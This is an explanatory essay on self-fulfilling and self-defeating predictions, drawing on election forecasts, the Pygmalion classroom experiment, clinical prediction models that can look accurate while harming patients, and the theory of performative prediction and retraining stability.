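Ismael notes that election forecasts can also influence who turns out to vote. Suppose 52,000 people favour one candidate and 48,000 favour her rival. If a forecast of her victory keeps a tenth of each group at home, she still gets 52 percent of the vote. If it keeps a tenth of her own supporters at home and none of her rival's, she gets 46,800 votes and loses, although nobody has changed their preference.

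The form of the forecast may also matter. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 52 percent of the vote, and the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, her chance of winning is about 84 percent. Supporters who hear only the 84 percent figure may think they can safely stay at home. If enough of them do, publishing the chance of winning makes her less likely to win than publishing the vote share would.

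## Can a prediction make itself true if its subject never hears of it?

Merton's depositors ruined their bank because they had heard the forecast, but a forecast can also come true because someone else believes it and treats the subject in a way that brings about the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. She has to know what she owes, but she doesn't have to suspect that the bank made a forecast or used a scan to make it.

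### Pupils whose teachers expect them to improve

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal first studied this effect in animals. Rats performed better for experimenters who expected them to, though the rats could not have known what was expected. According to Spitz (1999), Rosenthal thought the experimenters had mostly given the animals cues without realising it. He speculated in an article that children might respond to their teachers in the same way, as *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015) recounts. Lenore Jacobson, a school principal in South San Francisco, read the article and offered her help.

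*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment at Jacobson's school. The pupils took an ordinary intelligence test, which their teachers believed could identify children about to make rapid progress. Each teacher then received a list of pupils who would supposedly improve that year. Rosenthal and Jacobson had chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random, and they told the pupils nothing.

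A year after the first test, the listed pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the others 8.4. If the lists had no effect, chance would produce an advantage that large about twice in 100 such experiments. Most of the difference came from the two youngest grades:

| Grade | Average gain of listed pupils | Average gain of other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.4 (7 pupils) | 12.0 (48 pupils) |
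| 2 | 16.5 (12) | 7.0 (47) |
| 3 | 5.0 (14) | 5.0 (40) |
| 4 | 5.6 (12) | 2.2 (49) |
| 5 | 17.4 (9) | 17.5 (26) |
| 6 | 10.0 (11) | 10.7 (45) |

*Unfinished Pygmalion*, Snow's (1969) review of the book, argued that the test probably did not work for the youngest children. The test had no norms for IQs below 60, yet the first-graders had averaged 58 on its reasoning part at the start. One child's reasoning IQ rose from 17 to 148 and then fell to 110. The teachers also gave the test to their own classes, so conditions may have varied between classrooms.

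Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, reports that the difference between the groups disappears without five of the listed pupils. One pupil's score rose from 17 to 110, and another's from 113 to 211. Removing large gains from only one group would shrink any difference, so this doesn't prove that the lists had no effect. But each of the five had a score outside the range of the test's norms, so a result that depends on them is weak evidence.

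Rosenthal and Jacobson mention a repeat in two Midwestern schools, where the lists made no difference to total IQ. Listed boys there gained more in reasoning than other boys, but listed girls gained only about 5 points, while other girls gained about 15. In the first school, girls had benefited in reasoning and boys had not. Snow adds that the first school's teachers could not remember the names and said they had hardly glanced at the lists, which makes it harder to explain how the lists could have raised IQ.

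### How large is the effect?

Later research suggests the effect is real but usually small. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) cites a count by Jussim and Harber in which slightly over a third of the replications succeeded. Chance alone would produce about one success in 20, though the comparison is fair only if researchers publish their failures as readily as their successes.

Other studies measure the expectations teachers form on their own. Jussim puts the typical effect at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations of achievement for each standard deviation of expectation. On a test scored like an IQ test, that is 1.5 to 3 points. In a book chapter also called *Teacher Expectations*, he finds an average effect of 0.17 if every study counts equally, but 0.07 if larger studies count for more. He suspects that small studies mostly get published when they happen to find a large effect.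 Some of the largest effects he reports are among African-American pupils, poorer pupils and pupils with a history of low achievement.

Teachers set higher standards for pupils they expect to do well and treat them more warmly. A pupil who gets harder material may learn more without guessing why she got it. But the warmth may also raise her expectations of herself, in which case she has in a sense picked up the prediction. Pupils who never see the list can still notice how their teacher treats them, so these experiments cannot show how much of the effect occurs without pupils being aware of the prediction.

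### When doctors act on a forecast

An unconscious patient can't pick up anything from her doctor's manner. Suppose a model forecasts that 100 such patients will die. 60 of them would live with treatment, and none would live without it. If the doctors trust the forecast and withdraw treatment, all 100 die and the model's record looks perfect. If the doctors had ignored the forecast and continued treatment, the model would have been right about only 40 patients.

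*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual checks on a model's accuracy can miss this kind of harm. In its hypothetical example, a hospital wants to spare some patients with advanced cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those with the best predicted survival. The model predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefited from it.

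Some invented figures show what happens to the model's record. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital used to treat everybody:

| Alive after six months | Everybody treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the probability that it predicts a better outlook for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.71 because the two groups now differ more, even though 20 more patients have died.

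In this case, comparing the model's percentages with outcomes would reveal the problem. If it forecast 40 percent survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent of those patients survive, the model is no longer calibrated, meaning its probabilities do not match what happens. Good calibration is not reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it has made no difference to patients' outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or the treatments they changed had no effect.

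The forecast about the 100 unconscious patients might, for example, come from the records of a hospital that always left such patients untreated. It would be calibrated both before and after the hospital adopted it, and 60 patients whom the hospital could have saved would still die.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show in simulations that such harm can occur without extreme assumptions about how well treatments work, but they do not measure how often it occurs in real hospitals. They also point to small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook.

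### Warnings that prevent the harm

Doctors can also make a forecast false without telling the patient about it. Suppose a model picks out 100 high-risk patients, 30 of whom would have a heart attack if untreated, compared with 10 in every 100 other patients. Doctors prescribe tablets to the high-risk patients without mentioning the forecast, and only 10 of them have heart attacks.

Both groups now have the same rate of heart attacks, so the model's AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.5. The model looks worthless, although acting on its predictions has prevented 20 heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital might withdraw a useful model because its accuracy had dropped. Perdomo and colleagues mention that a forecast of crime in one area can similarly lead police to send patrols that deter it.

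Updating the model could make matters worse. If the hospital fits a new model to the latest records and ignores who took the tablets, the model will predict no greater risk for the high-risk patients than for anyone else. The doctors will stop prescribing, the heart attacks will return, and the next update will identify the same patients as high-risk again. This cycle could repeat indefinitely.

### Models that change the population they predict

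Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their theory covers both people who learn a scoring rule and adapt to it and people who have never heard of the model. It represents the population's reaction as a function D, where D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when an institution uses the model θ.

Institutions often deal with changing data by retraining:

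1. They use the current model to make decisions.
2. They collect data on what happens to people under those decisions.
3. They fit a new model to these data and start again.

A model is stable, or a fixed point of retraining, if retraining returns the same model. Suppose that 4 percent of a bank's borrowers would default if it expected no defaults, and that for each percentage point of defaults it forecasts, the bank raises interest rates enough to add 0.6 points to the default rate. If the bank first forecasts 4 percent and then uses each new default rate as its next forecast, much as the election forecaster did with vote shares, its forecasts rise towards 10 percent, where forecast and outcome agree.

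Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, which measures the model's error. The loss must curve upwards around its lowest point by at least γ, and β limits how quickly its slope can change when the model or the data change. For a forecast of a single number judged by squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if the outcome moves by less than one point for each point in the forecast. The bank's borrowers meet this condition, at 0.6 points, but the heart patients do not, because their treatment changes abruptly when the model stops picking them out.

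The stable forecast of 10 percent is correct, but it isn't good for borrowers. Six in ten defaults would not have happened if the bank had expected no defaults and set its interest rates accordingly.

The stable forecast does not have the smallest error either. If each default counts as 1 and each repaid loan as 0, a forecast of 10 percent has an average squared error of 0.09 when 10 percent default. A forecast of zero would lead to 4 percent defaulting, so it would be four points too low, but its error would be only 0.04 because borrowers who nearly all repay are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the smallest error on the data it brings about. They show that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is suitably well behaved and the population reacts only weakly.

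Even an optimal model may be terrible for the people it describes. Once the doctors withdraw treatment, the forecast that all 100 unconscious patients will die has no error, so it is optimal. It is also stable, because retraining on their deaths would produce the same forecast.

Much of the research still focuses on finding stable models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that researchers use them as a substitute for optimal models because they are easier to find and certify, and because the main methods require only retraining. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most results about when retraining settles assume that the population reacts smoothly to changes in the model. Those results don't cover the hospital that prescribes tablets to patients above a certain risk and nothing to those below it.

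### Telling foresight from influence

Suppose two hospitals each report that their model expected 100 patients to die, that doctors withdrew treatment, and that all 100 died. In one hospital, treatment would have saved 60 of them, and in the other it would have saved nobody. As with the newspaper that forecast a bank run, we can't tell from the models' identical records which one led to avoidable deaths. To find out, we would need to know how many similar patients survive when doctors continue treatment regardless of the forecast.

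Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and the others do not. The difference in their patients' average outcomes shows whether using the model helps or harms. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital adopts the model is a poor way to find this out, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

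Researchers could also run the model on the second group's patients and keep the forecasts sealed. This would show how well the model predicts what happens under ordinary care. Suppose the model forecasts death for 100 patients in each group. If 40 die in the group with sealed forecasts and all 100 die in the group whose doctors saw them, then showing doctors the forecasts caused about 60 deaths.

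Rosenthal and Jacobson's design separates foresight from influence in another way. The pupils are listed at random, so the list involves no foresight. If the listed pupils really learn more, and chance can't explain the difference, the list must have influenced them. The design cannot show how accurate teachers' own expectations are.

To estimate how much teachers' expectations influence achievement, researchers measure expectations early in the year and achievement late in the year, and adjust for pupils' earlier results and background. Jussim concludes from such studies that accuracy accounts for about two thirds to three quarters of the link between expectation and achievement, and self-fulfilling prophecy for the rest. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, also suggest that accuracy may matter more than self-fulfilling prophecy. The method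 may overstate influence, because a teacher might correctly predict a pupil's progress from something the researchers did not measure, such as that the pupil has just begun to enjoy reading, and this would be counted as influence.

Who measures the outcome also matters. Teachers' expectations predict the grades they give better than they predict scores on standardised tests, probably because a teacher who expects good work marks it more generously. An examiner who has not seen the forecast would avoid this problem.

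None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the subject's own knowledge of the prediction. To do that, researchers could choose at random whether to tell a forecast to the teacher, the pupil, both or neither, then ask the pupils at the end of the year what they thought their teacher had expected.
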